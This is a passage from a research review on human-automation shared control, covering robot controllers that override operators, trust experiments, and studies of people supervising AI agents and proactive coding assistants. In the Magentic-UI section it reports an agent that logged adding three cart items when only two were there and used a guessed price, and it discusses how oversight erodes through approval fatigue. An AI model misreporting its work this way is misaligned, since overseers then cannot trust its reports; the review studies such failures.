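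The researchers blame a conflict for control, in which the person and the machine repeatedly override each other. The controller measured progress towards the middle of each room. An operator who drove up to a hazard sign to read it was doing something useful, but by that measure the robot had stopped making progress. The controller therefore switched to autonomous driving, and the operator switched back to finish looking. The same thing happened when people struggled to get past the box. After each switch, the controller had to wait a couple of seconds before switching again, but many of these manoeuvres took longer.

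The counts fit this explanation. The controller averaged 3.4 switches per trip, which leaves about 11.7 for the operator. That is 2.6 more than operators made when nothing could override them, roughly the number expected if they had undone most of the controller's switches. Trips on which the controller switched more often also took longer (*r* = 0.68). But slow operators would have triggered more switches even if the controller did not hinder them, and the researchers did not count conflicts directly.

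Participants said they generally trusted the controller because some of its switches had made sense, but they felt less free to drive and found it intrusive at times. Some thought it unnecessary because switching by hand was easy. Their comments suggest that conflict for control can annoy people, and perhaps slow them down, without destroying their trust. The consequences can be far worse in an aircraft. In the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system repeatedly pushed the nose down against the pilots' efforts.

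The difference between the two experiments may come from how much freedom each task allowed. In the maze, the operator's goal for the robot almost always matched the controller's, whereas in the offices the operator's goal could change while the controller's stayed the same. The same controller can therefore suit one task well and another badly. Chiou and colleagues suggest that future controllers should predict the operator's intentions, explain their switches or negotiate before taking over.

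### A controller that looks ahead

Ramesh, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems*, tried to reduce these conflicts by acting before the robot got into trouble. Their predictive controller divides the robot's planned route into areas and considers which hazards lie in the next one: laser noise, uneven ground, both or neither. For each hazard it has a table of how well the robot held up in earlier simulations, in each mode, on a combined measure called robot health. It then picks the mode with the higher expected health:

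best mode = the mode *m* that maximises *H*(hazards in the next area, *m*)

The researchers tested 15 people in a simulated search-and-rescue course and got usable data from 14. Each person drove once with this controller and once with the older one, which waits until progress has slowed. They also solved rotation puzzles when they had time. The researchers told participants that neither they nor the controller had final authority, and asked them to say "conflict" whenever they overrode the controller. The experimenter separately counted each time a person reversed the controller's switch within two seconds.

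| | Older controller | Predictive controller |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts counted by the experimenter | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Conflicts reported by the operator | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Time to complete the course | 170.9 s | 177.8 s |
| Time to answer a puzzle | 7.9 s | 10.4 s |
| Share of time in autonomous mode | 64% | 55% |

By the experimenter's count, people had a conflict about every 27 seconds with the older controller and every 80 seconds with the predictive one. Completion times did not differ significantly, however, and people took significantly longer over the puzzles with the predictive controller, probably because it had them drive by hand more often. They may have spent any time saved by avoiding conflicts on this extra driving. With only 14 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest gain in speed. Still, the results don't support the idea that conflict had slowed people down in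 the university building.

Nine of the 14 said they would rather use the predictive controller in future, four saw no difference and one preferred the older controller. Several said they trusted the predictive controller's switches more, though again the researchers did not measure trust. Most therefore preferred a controller that had not made them faster and had slowed their work on the puzzles. Their preference may have been reasonable if they valued a calmer drive more than answering the puzzles quickly.

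The participant who preferred the older controller said that it made silly mistakes, which were easy to spot and correct, whereas the predictive one might make smarter mistakes that were harder to detect. This is close to Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously. The researchers had also programmed the predictive controller with the hazards in each area, an advantage that a real robot would lack. A robot in an unfamiliar building would have to recognise the hazards itself, and its mistakes might bring the conflicts back.

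### Trust over repeated trips

Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021), in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, measured trust. Twenty people each drove a simulated robot to a victim and back five times. For ten of them, only the participant could switch modes. For the other ten, the robot could switch modes too, using the 2019 controller. After each trip, participants rated statements such as "I trusted the robot to do the right thing at the right time" from 1 to 5.

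Trust averaged 4.7 when both the operator and the robot could switch and 4.4 when only the operator could, but the difference was not significant. In the group that shared control, trust rose significantly, from 4.6 on the first trip to 4.9 on the last. In the other group it rose from 4.35 to 4.55, which was not significant. The two rises were almost the same size, and the researchers would have had to compare them directly to show that sharing control builds trust faster. Trust was also already close to the top of the scale, which left little room for it to rise. The results do suggest that a robot's power to take over doesn't necessarily cause distrust, at least on a simple trip between two fixed points.

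People who shared control also became more confident in themselves, from 3.75 to 4.5, a larger rise than in their trust in the robot. In Lee and Moray's theory, such a shift should make people more likely to drive by hand. The experiment found no correlation between trust and the share of time people spent in autonomous mode, which averaged nearly 80%. But with ten people in a group, a correlation must be about 0.65 to be significant, so a moderate one would have gone unnoticed.

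The researchers also measured locus of control, which is how far people believe that their own actions, rather than luck or other people, determine what happens to them. When only the operator could switch modes, people who believed more strongly in their own control trusted the robot less (*ρ* = −0.67). This pattern did not appear when the robot could switch too. The researchers suggest that people who dislike giving up control never saw what the robot could do unless it took over by itself. Disuse would then sustain itself, but these people should also have spent less time in autonomous mode, and the researchers found no sign that they did. The correlation is also only just significant and is one of many that they tested, so it may be due to chance.

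Among people who shared control, those who felt that they and the robot understood each other finished faster and switched modes less. Understanding may have made them better operators, or a smooth trip may have made them feel that they understood the robot.

### Who should choose the level of autonomy

With a single robot, every dispute over control interrupts the whole mission. Hardin and Goodrich (2009), in *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, instead studied one person supervising 200 simulated robots as they searched a wilderness for five missing people. Ten items from each person's backpack lay scattered nearby as clues, among hundreds of irrelevant objects. When a robot found an object, the supervisor had to decide whether it was a clue.

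A robot could search a wide area of its own choosing, search closely around a clue, or search an area that the supervisor had assigned and then wait. The researchers compared three ways of choosing between these levels of autonomy:

- *Machine-chosen*: the robots decided for themselves, and started a close search when the supervisor confirmed a clue. The supervisor could not direct them.
- *User-chosen*: the supervisor made every change, and robots that had finished an assigned search stood idle until they got new orders.
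- *Mixed*: the supervisor could direct any robot, but a robot that had finished its task chose the next area itself.

In an experiment with 12 people, doubling the number of irrelevant objects made supervisors slower to classify what the robots found, but did not affect the number of missing people found. The choice of control arrangement made no significant difference to that number either. The robots searched well enough that human guidance added little.

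The researchers then made the robots slower and less likely to notice things, and tested 18 more people. This time, the arrangement affected the results. Mixed teams had the best chance of success, at about 57%, based on where the robots searched and how likely they were to spot someone. User-chosen teams came second and machine-chosen teams last. Mixed and user-chosen teams found about the same number of missing people, while machine-chosen teams found significantly fewer.

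| | Machine-chosen | User-chosen | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground covered | almost 90% | under 55% | 63% |
| Share of time robots were idle | none | 18% | none |
| Time to classify an object (simulator steps) | 163 | 923 | 550 |

The machine-chosen robots covered the most ground but found the fewest people, and 88% of the many objects they collected were irrelevant. A designer who measured success by the area searched, or by how quickly the supervisor dealt with each object, would have picked the worst arrangement.

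This doesn't prove that users are better than machines at choosing a level of autonomy. Supervisors in the machine-chosen condition also lost the ability to say where the robots should look, and that may be what hurt the search. The supervisors didn't use their authority especially well. They often sent robots across the map when others were closer, and a map of likely locations helped them surprisingly little.

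Hardin and Goodrich think the mixed teams did well because the person and the robots had complementary abilities, the display made it easy to direct many robots, and the robots could make progress without waiting for orders. A supervisor of 200 robots can override a few, even unwisely, while the rest carry on. This may be why shared control helped here but not in the university building, where there was only one robot to control. Hardin and Goodrich did not ask supervisors which arrangement they trusted or preferred.

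In *Dynamic Robot Autonomy*, Schermerhorn and Scheutz looked at whether people accept a robot that makes such choices for itself. Ten students each played the leader of a team exploring a planet. The student measured rocks while a simulated robot looked for a spot with good enough reception to send the results to a spacecraft. If the team sent nothing before time ran out, the mission failed. Every student worked with two versions of the robot, one that only obeyed spoken commands and one that could also act on its own.

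The independent robot had three goals: to obey commands, to find a good spot and to send the data in time. Each goal's priority was its importance multiplied by its urgency. The urgency of obeying stayed constant, while that of the other goals rose steadily towards the deadline:

urgency = *u*(min) + (*u*(max) − *u*(min)) × time elapsed / time allowed

Suppose all the goals are equally important, obeying has an urgency of 0.6, and the urgency of sending the data rises from 0.2 to 1 over a four-minute mission. The robot will put obeying first for two minutes. After that, it will put sending the data first, even if the student tells it to do something else. Like Horvitz's assistant, it becomes more ready to act as the harm from waiting grows.

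The students accepted this independence. They found the independent robot easier to interact with and saw it more as a member of the team, and there was evidence that it reduced their mental load. The study included only ten students, so it is weak evidence of how common such acceptance would be. The robot also acted only toward goals that the students shared, so they had few reasons to fight it for control. The operators who found its initiative intrusive were those who wanted a closer look at a hazard sign, a goal that the robot had no information about.

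### The robot that scored best and pleased least

The clearest split between performance and preference comes from *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024). Participants played a game in which they steered a robot across a frozen lake, shown as an eight-by-eight grid. Some squares had holes, and others were slippery and made the robot fall into a hole and start again.

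Neither the person nor the robot could see the lake reliably. They each got information about the four neighbouring squares, and some of it was wrong. Fog covered part of the map and affected only the person:

| Accuracy at identifying slippery squares | In fog | Outside fog |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 40% | 90% |
| Robot | 75% | 75% |

A well-calibrated player would therefore follow the robot in the fog and rely on their own eyes elsewhere. The player could also use a perfect sensor, at a price. The score for a round was:

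80 − steps taken − 10 × falls − 2 × uses of the sensor + 30 for reaching the goal

Someone who reached the goal in 20 steps after one fall and three uses of the sensor would score 80 − 20 − 10 − 6 + 30 = 74.

Thirty people played, and the researchers analysed the results of 29. Each played two rounds with each of five styles of robot:

- a robot that never intervened;
- a robot that interrupted, by blocking the player's move;
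- a robot that took control, by making a different move instead;
- a robot that interrupted and explained why;
- a robot that took control and explained why.

The four robots that intervened all did so under the same rule. They intervened if they predicted that the player's move would lead to a hole, a slippery square or a much longer route, and gave way if the player insisted. Any difference between them should therefore come from how they intervened and how people reacted.

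Teams scored higher with any of these four robots than with no help, and highest when the robot took control. Taking control likely worked better than interrupting because a player whose move the robot blocks in the fog still has to choose another one with poor information. Explanations made the robots more popular but made no significant difference to the score. Most players liked the robot that interrupted and explained best, and the one that took control without explaining least.

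The researchers reported a statistical power of 0.37 for the comparison of scores. Power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real, and researchers usually aim for at least 0.8. Low power is mainly a reason to doubt the findings of no difference, since explanations may have helped or hurt the scores by an amount too small to detect with 29 people. It also means that a larger experiment is needed to confirm the gap between taking control and merely interrupting. The evidence that some intervention is better than none is stronger. The preprint of *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (2024) reports a different analysis, which accounted for the same person having played every round, and all four robots again clearly beat no help.

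The paper reports how players ranked these five styles but not how much they trusted them, so it is better evidence about preference than about distrust. A player might think the robot chose good moves and still dislike it because they resent losing the controls.

The experiment also doesn't show which robot a designer should choose. Natarajan and colleagues warn that people may eventually abandon a robot that keeps taking control, and that it would then lose its advantage. The worry is reasonable, because if people stopped using it, the team would score the same as one with a robot that never helps. But players had only two rounds with each robot and couldn't switch it off. To test the warning, researchers would have to let people play for weeks and choose whether to keep the robot's help.

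### A robot that estimates whether people will go along with it

The researchers' answer was a second robot that learns how each player reacts and chooses its style to suit. It estimates the player's willingness to comply, which here means accepting an intervention rather than resisting it. After each move the player makes, the robot goes through these steps:

1. It starts from its current estimate of the probability that this player will accept an intervention. At the beginning of a game it treats every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, so its best guess is 50%.
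2. It considers its options: letting the move go ahead, interrupting or taking control, with or without an explanation.
3. It runs 100 quick simulations of how the game might continue. In each, it draws a compliance rate from its estimate and uses this to predict whether the player will accept or resist. It assumes that a player who resists is equally likely to use the sensor or to move the opposite way.
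4. It adds up the points in each simulated game, trying promising options more often than poor ones, and picks the option with the best average.
5. It watches what the player really does next and updates its estimate.

The update is simple counting. If a player has accepted *a* interventions and resisted *r*, the average of the robot's estimate is:

(*a* + 1) / (*a* + *r* + 2)

After three acceptances and one refusal, the estimate is 4/6, or 67%. Another refusal lowers it to 4/7, or 57%. The estimate moves quickly at first and more slowly as evidence builds up. The robot keeps a collection of such estimates, which lets it measure its uncertainty.

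A simplified example shows why the estimate matters. Suppose the player's next move leads into a hole, which loses 10 points, and an interruption wastes one step, which loses one point. If the player accepts 80% of interventions, interrupting gains 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 points on average. If the player accepts only 20%, it gains one point on average, and the robot may do better to try something else.

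A weakness of the method is that it estimates a single tendency for each player and does not record where the player refused help. A sensible player who accepts help in the fog and refuses it elsewhere could look the same as one who accepts or refuses at random. In Lee and See's terms, the robot's estimate of the player has low specificity. A robot that kept separate estimates for fog and clear ice could learn when to heed the player's resistance.

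Before trying the method on people, the researchers tested it on simulated players. In one set of tests, the robot averaged about 80 points, compared with 18 for the same kind of planner without a model of the player. Giving that planner five times as many simulations raised its score only to 35. Predicting the player's reactions therefore helped much more than extra computing, but the researchers had designed the simulated players themselves, so the test favoured their assumptions.

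They then recruited 28 new people and analysed the results of 25. Each played two rounds with the adaptive robot, two with robots that followed the earlier fixed rule and explained themselves, and two with a saboteur robot that used the adaptive method to minimise the score. Players could use the sensor only five times, so they had to depend more on the robot.

The adaptive robot's teams scored significantly higher than the fixed robots' teams, and the saboteur drove scores below zero. Players also trusted the adaptive robot significantly more than the fixed ones and said they were more willing to comply with it. The trust questionnaire came from Muir's work and asked about predictability, dependability, faith and overall trust. Of the 25 players, 17 liked the adaptive robot best, five preferred the fixed robots and three didn't answer. Natarajan and colleagues also report that players found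 the adaptive robot more likeable than the others, but in the supplement to the preprint its likeability did not differ significantly from that of the fixed robots.

Performance, trust and preference can therefore rise together when a robot intervenes well. Part of this agreement is unsurprising, since everyone who answered gave the lowest rank to the saboteur, which dropped them into holes. The comparison with the fixed robots is more informative, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of estimating compliance, because the adaptive robot also looked further ahead and could vary its style. The simulations suggest that the estimate matters. Confirming this would require a test on people that compares the adaptive robot with one that looks equally far ahead but has no model of the player.

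## Experiments on supervising AI agents

People who ask an AI agent to compare prices or book a trip often do other work and come back to a finished result, whereas someone steering a robot usually watches it move. Users of AI agents therefore have to decide what to check, when, and how closely.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft program whose agent uses a web browser, files and code. Its user has four jobs:

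- to approve or edit the agent's plan before it starts;
- to approve any action that the agent can't undo, such as a payment;
- to take over the browser if the agent gets stuck;
- to check the final answer against a record of the agent's steps, which includes its explanations and screenshots.

### Approving a plan

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested whether people judge an agent more accurately if they take part in its work. They recruited 347 people online and, after exclusions such as failed attention checks, analysed the results of 248. Each person did six simulated everyday tasks with an agent that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI chat model. The agent wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action. Three of the six plans had flaws.

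Some people could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, while others had to accept it. In each group, some then approved or corrected each action while others let the agent run, which made four arrangements in all. The researchers asked everyone whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted trust as calibrated if the person trusted a plan with top marks for quality or distrusted one with lower marks.

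| | User accepts everything | User checks actions only | User edits plan only | User does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated trust in the plan | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Correct results, all tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Setting an alarm (sound plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Planning a trip (sound plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

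He and colleagues had expected editing the plans to make people more critical, as debugging does. But calibration stayed at about 50%. Half the plans were sound, so someone who trusted every plan would get the same score, and most people came close to doing that. Depending on the task and arrangement, 75% to 97% of people had calibrated trust in the sound plans, but only 3% to 27% did in the flawed ones. The flaws were easy to miss because all the plans were neatly organised and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

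Editing helped with one flawed plan but harmed the sound ones. The flawed plan, for the currency task, put two transactions into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it always left one out. Users could fix this by splitting the step, but few did. In the alarm task, editing the plan and then letting the agent run cut its success rate from 95% to 75%. Across all six tasks, full automation (54%) and full involvement (56%) did not differ significantly. Involvement raised people's workload and lowered their confidence, but did not significantly change their answers on a trust questionnaire.

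The measure of calibration is open to criticism because it depends on the quality of the plan and not on the outcome. In a credit card task, the agent got the right result 78% of the time from a flawed plan, but He and colleagues counted trust in that plan as miscalibrated. They counted trust in the trip plan as calibrated because the plan was sound, even though the agent usually went on to pick an itinerary that didn't fit the request.

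The trip task also shows that a plan can give little protection against errors. Across the experiment, about a third of the plans with top marks still led to wrong results, usually because the agent filled in a detail wrongly or failed to produce a usable action. People who approved each action had a chance to catch the bad itinerary. Their success rate was about four times that of people who let the agent run, but it was still below one quarter.

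### Checking a result against the record

In the first of their three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology company to run three tasks at once in Magentic-UI. Some attempts ran out of time or hit technical problems. Among the rest, person and agent together failed:

- 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart;
- 5 of 10 attempts to list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site;
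- 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

In the only pizza failure, the agent recorded that it had added three items to the cart, which held only two. The participant read the record and believed it. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate instead. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right figure.

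In these tasks, people let errors through even when the program gave them a full record and the means to step in. Participants found the record long and repetitive, and many looked closely only if something in the final answer seemed odd. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. Nobody did the tasks without the agent, so the failures don't show how much better or worse a person would have done alone.

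The second study tested three shorter ways to present the record. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation summary explained the answer in a paragraph, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions, such as that the family would bring no guests. Twelve employees, eight of them from the first study, judged finished answers from an agent running on GPT-4o.

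| | Flowchart | Citation summary | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right answers accepted | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per answer | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |

The percentages of wrong answers caught correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23, so each increase is only three answers. Each display also had its own questions, and those for the specification may have been easier. People spent longer with the specification and went back to the full record more often, which may be why they caught more wrong answers with it.

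### Why a reasonable process misled people

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same. For the aquarium question, a sensible process is to find both prices, multiply the daily price by the number of visits and subtract. An agent can follow those steps exactly and still get the wrong answer if it guessed one of the prices.

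Reviewing an agent's process is more useful for rejecting an answer than for confirming it, because wrong answers can also come from a process that looks sensible. Suppose half of an agent's answers are wrong, and its outline looks sensible for 95% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones. A sensible outline then raises the chance that the answer is right from 50% to only 53%. A strange outline is stronger evidence, since the answer is then wrong 75% of the time. This fits the study, in which some participants caught errors by noticing that the agent had skipped a step.

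### A display that raised confidence

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full record in one display. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked to the relevant screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5, four with this display and four with one like Magentic-UI's own. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web, and the researchers asked them to take about five minutes per answer.

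| | Original display | New display | Effect size (*g*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time to judge an answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 |
| Time when the person caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Confidence when the person missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The new display helped people find errors faster but didn't help them find more. The paper's averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from how people judged right answers, two of which they had rejected with the original display.

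The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, people who accepted an answer were more confident when it was right (5.0) than when it was wrong (3.6), so their doubts were a useful warning. With the new display, they were about as confident in right answers (4.7) as in wrong ones (4.8), so doubt no longer signalled an error. The ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own account, so users saw a green tick even when the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement. A display that checked each requirement independently might have worked better.

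With only 12 participants, all these estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the faster error-finding runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the result is consistent with no effect. The interval for misplaced confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, but the true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation counted several judgements by the same person as if they came from different people. The participants also worked in technology and had used agents before, so other users might check less carefully.

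People who want to check an agent's work afterwards may have no record to check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out scientific research by themselves. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but had released the random seeds or records of steps needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

### When an assistant should interrupt

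Some assistants also offer help without being asked, so their designers face the choice that Horvitz analysed with LookOut. Programming is a good setting for experiments on this because the assistant has access to the user's work and researchers can test the finished code.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Need Help?*, had 65 students write code for 20 minutes each with an ordinary chat assistant and a proactive one, both running on GPT-4o, in random order. Each student got one of three proactive versions. The two moderate versions made up to three suggestions at a time when the student paused, at most once every 20 seconds, and one of them could also preview a change in the student's code. The frequent version made up to five suggestions at a time and waited only five seconds between rounds.

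| | Moderate | Moderate with previews | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in tests passed | 18% | 12% | 12% |
| Students who preferred it to the ordinary assistant | 90% | 80% | 47% |

All three versions of the assistant significantly increased the number of tests that students' code passed, but students liked the frequent version much less and called it "distracting" and "annoying". A designer who looked only at test results would have seen little wrong with that version. Users might switch it off if they can and lose the benefit, as with the warnings that drivers find annoying.

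The gain in output may come from the proactive assistants' direct access to students' code, rather than from good timing or unrequested help. Students using the ordinary assistant had to copy their code into the chat. To isolate the effect of proactivity, Chen and colleagues would have needed an assistant that could see the code but waited for a request.

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of one GPT-4 assistant. Eighteen students each used all three. The first only responded to prompts, the second also sent messages and edited code unasked, and the third did the same as the second and also showed its cursor and what it was working on.

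| | Responds to prompts only | Proactive | Proactive and visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to take in each response | 34.5 s | 19.8 s | 18.7 s |
| Feeling of disruption (1–7) | 1.6 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Awareness of what the AI was doing (1–7) | 6.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

Students took in the proactive assistants' messages faster, perhaps partly because many were short acknowledgements. But these assistants were also more disruptive, and they didn't measurably speed up the tasks. Making the assistant visible seems to have helped, but the fall in disruption from 4.6 to 3.8 was not significant. One student described "fighting against the AI" as it changed code they were still planning. Operators struggled with Chiou's controller in much the same way.

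The proactive versions intervened 398 times. Students used 53% of these interventions, ignored or didn't notice 35%, and found 12% disruptive. Interventions worked well after a student had run the program or pasted in several lines of code, but badly when a student had stopped typing. Students explained that they were often thinking hard during long pauses, which Pu and colleagues had taken as a sign of spare attention. In Horvitz's terms, the assistant was interrupting when an unwanted offer did the most harm.

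In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) studied 15 professional programmers who used a proactive AI assistant in their own work for five days. The programmers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came after they had committed code (saved a finished piece of work to the project's history). They dismissed 62% of the suggestions that came just after they had rejected one of the AI's edits. Timing may not be the only reason for the difference, since someone who has just rejected an edit has also just seen the AI get something wrong.

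The programmers also needed 45 seconds on average to take in a proactive suggestion and 101 seconds for a response they had asked for. Kuo and colleagues take this as a sign that well-timed help fits better with what people are thinking about. But programmers may ask for help mainly with harder problems, and the answers to those would take longer to read regardless of timing.

### Whether supervision weakens the supervisor

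Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that better displays and timing won't be enough, because supervising an agent wears away the abilities that supervision requires. Their argument has four steps:

1. An agent's user has to pursue their own goal while approving a stream of requests, and after a while they stop reading what they approve. This is called approval fatigue.
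2. The agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can review them, so the user loses track of what it is doing.
3. The more work the agent does, the less the user practises, and the skills they would need to spot a mistake fade, as Bainbridge argued about process plants.
4. If developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired user's approval rewards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next version of the agent is then even easier to approve without thinking.

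The studies of Magentic-UI support the second step, since people found the record overwhelming and missed many errors. But the studies don't show that supervising agents made anyone worse at supervising them. Each session lasted about an hour, so participants were still fairly fresh when they missed errors. To show a decline, researchers would have to follow supervisors for months and compare them with people doing the same work without an agent. Mitchell and colleagues draw on studies of lost skills and weaker critical thinking among people who use AI, but much of that evidence concerns chatbots and older kinds of automation. The fourth step is a prediction, and the researchers call the feedback loop "potential".

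Some studies have also found that people improve agents' results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite studies of Magentic-UI and two similar systems, Cocoa and CowPilot, in which a person and an agent together did better than the agent alone. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people corrected some trips and currency exchanges that the agent would have got wrong. These findings suggest that agents have not yet made human involvement pointless. People's usefulness could still decline slowly, because someone who helps an agent this year may help it less after two years of approving its work.

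Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people documents to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. This difference makes supervision harder to learn, but it doesn't show that people can't learn it. Several participants in the first Magentic-UI study expected to learn with more practice where the agent tended to fail, and to check there.

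Another objection is that better records and explanations will solve the problem. The reply is that people need attention and judgement to use an explanation, and those are the abilities at risk. The third Magentic-UI study gives this reply some support, since people missed just as many errors when they used a display designed to help find them. The last objection is that well-aligned agents won't need supervision. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has built such agents, and that training on users' preferences can favour agreeable answers over careful ones.

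Mitchell and colleagues' remedies include having people write down their own decision before they see the agent's, grouping related actions for the user to review together, enforcing breaks, and requiring regular practice without AI. Having people decide first had mixed results in the experiments on advice from machines. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse.

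### Supervising agents that rarely fail

The agent in the planning experiment got nearly half of its tasks wrong, and the researchers in the third Magentic-UI study deliberately made half of the answers wrong. Newer agents fail much less often on simple tasks like these, so a person who checks their work will find an error less often.

In the third Magentic-UI study, people caught 54% of wrong answers, rejected 4% of right ones and took nearly four minutes per answer, averaged over both displays. The table applies those rates to a supervisor checking 1,000 answers.

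| | Half of the answers wrong | 1% of the answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 500 | 10 |
| Wrong answers caught | 271 | 5 |
| Right answers rejected | 21 | 41 |
| Rejections that are justified | 93% | 12% |
| Checking time per error caught | 14 minutes | nearly 12 hours |

With the better agent, far fewer wrong answers get through, but most of the supervisor's objections are mistaken. Checking every answer is worthwhile only if an uncaught error does more harm than losing about 12 hours of work. It therefore makes sense to check payments and deletions carefully but only glance at a list of recipes. A user who skips the other checks may be relying on the agent appropriately, even though they will miss some errors.

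The detection rate would probably fall too. People miss a larger share of rare targets than of common ones, and someone who has just seen 99 good answers has good reason to expect another. Checkers also get little practice, catching only five real errors in 63 hours of checking. Planted errors would give them more practice and show how many they miss, but only if the planted errors resembled the agent's real ones.

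Users would still have some reason to check an agent that made fewer errors. In the first Magentic-UI study, people changed their minds about what they wanted once they saw what the agent had found. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three people who noticed each wanted a different calculation. The agent had also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents could get a different price. No agent could have settled these points correctly without asking or knowing more about the user, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that asking about every such choice would burden the user. An agent could apply Horvitz's rule and ask only when a wrong assumption would do more harm than the interruption.

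## Meta-analyses: what many experiments show together

Many of the experiments on robots and AI agents had fewer than 30 participants, too few to detect a modest effect reliably. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments on the same question, which gives a more precise estimate of the average effect and can show whether the results depend on the task or the design.

### How pooling works

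One experiment may measure time in seconds and another may count errors, so researchers first convert each result to an effect size. One effect size, Hedges' *g*, is the difference between two conditions' averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If an aid raises the average score from 70 to 75, and scores have a standard deviation of 10, *g* is about 0.5.

The researchers then average the effects, giving more weight to the more precise ones:

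weight = 1 / (*v* + *b*)

Here *v* is the variance that chance adds to one experiment's estimate, and *b* is the variance of the true effect between experiments. Suppose a large experiment finds an effect of 0.2 with *v* = 0.02, and a small one finds 0.8 with *v* = 0.2. If the true effect is the same in both experiments, *b* is zero and the weighted average is 0.25. If *b* is 0.2, the small experiment counts for more and the weighted average is 0.41.

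Pooling doesn't remove the experiments' weaknesses, such as short tasks and inexperienced participants. Journals may also be more likely to publish striking results.

The experiments may also have too little in common. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorted 53 papers on "human-AI teams" into five types of team. In one paper, a person and an AI used facial recognition to control entry to a building. In another, two people and an AI took aerial reconnaissance photographs. Hughes and Habli question whether findings transfer from one type to another.

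### The 70% figure

In *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007), Wickens and Dixon asked how reliable an aid has to be before it is better than no aid. They collected 16 studies of people working with an imperfect aid. In all of them, people could check the raw information for themselves and knew that the aid made mistakes. Reliability was the share of all cases that the aid got right:

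reliability = (faults announced + correct silences) / all cases

The studies provided 35 comparisons between people with an aid and people without one. Wickens and Dixon scored a comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, 0 if there was no significant difference and −1 if they did significantly worse. They gave a few scores of 2 or −2 to studies that tested several levels of reliability. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. Below that point, an aid was more likely to harm performance than to improve it.

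These scores treat a barely significant result like an overwhelming one, and they depend on how many people took part. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, therefore redid the analysis with effect sizes for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They kept nine of the 16 studies and added three. Their line was:

effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The estimated effect crosses zero at 65% reliability, close to the original figure, but the confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%. Reliability accounts for only 24% of the variation in the effects.

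The threshold also depends on the only two of the 12 studies that found an aid did any harm. Without them, there would be no crossing point to estimate. Both studies, the simulated drone flights and the joystick task with the awkward gauge, came from Wickens and Dixon's own research group. In the joystick task, an aid that was right 60% of the time but gave many false alarms lowered performance by more than two standard deviations. In another group's visual search experiment, an aid that was right 67% of the time raised performance by about three. A seven-point difference in reliability can't plausibly explain that gap, so the task and the kind of error must matter a great deal.

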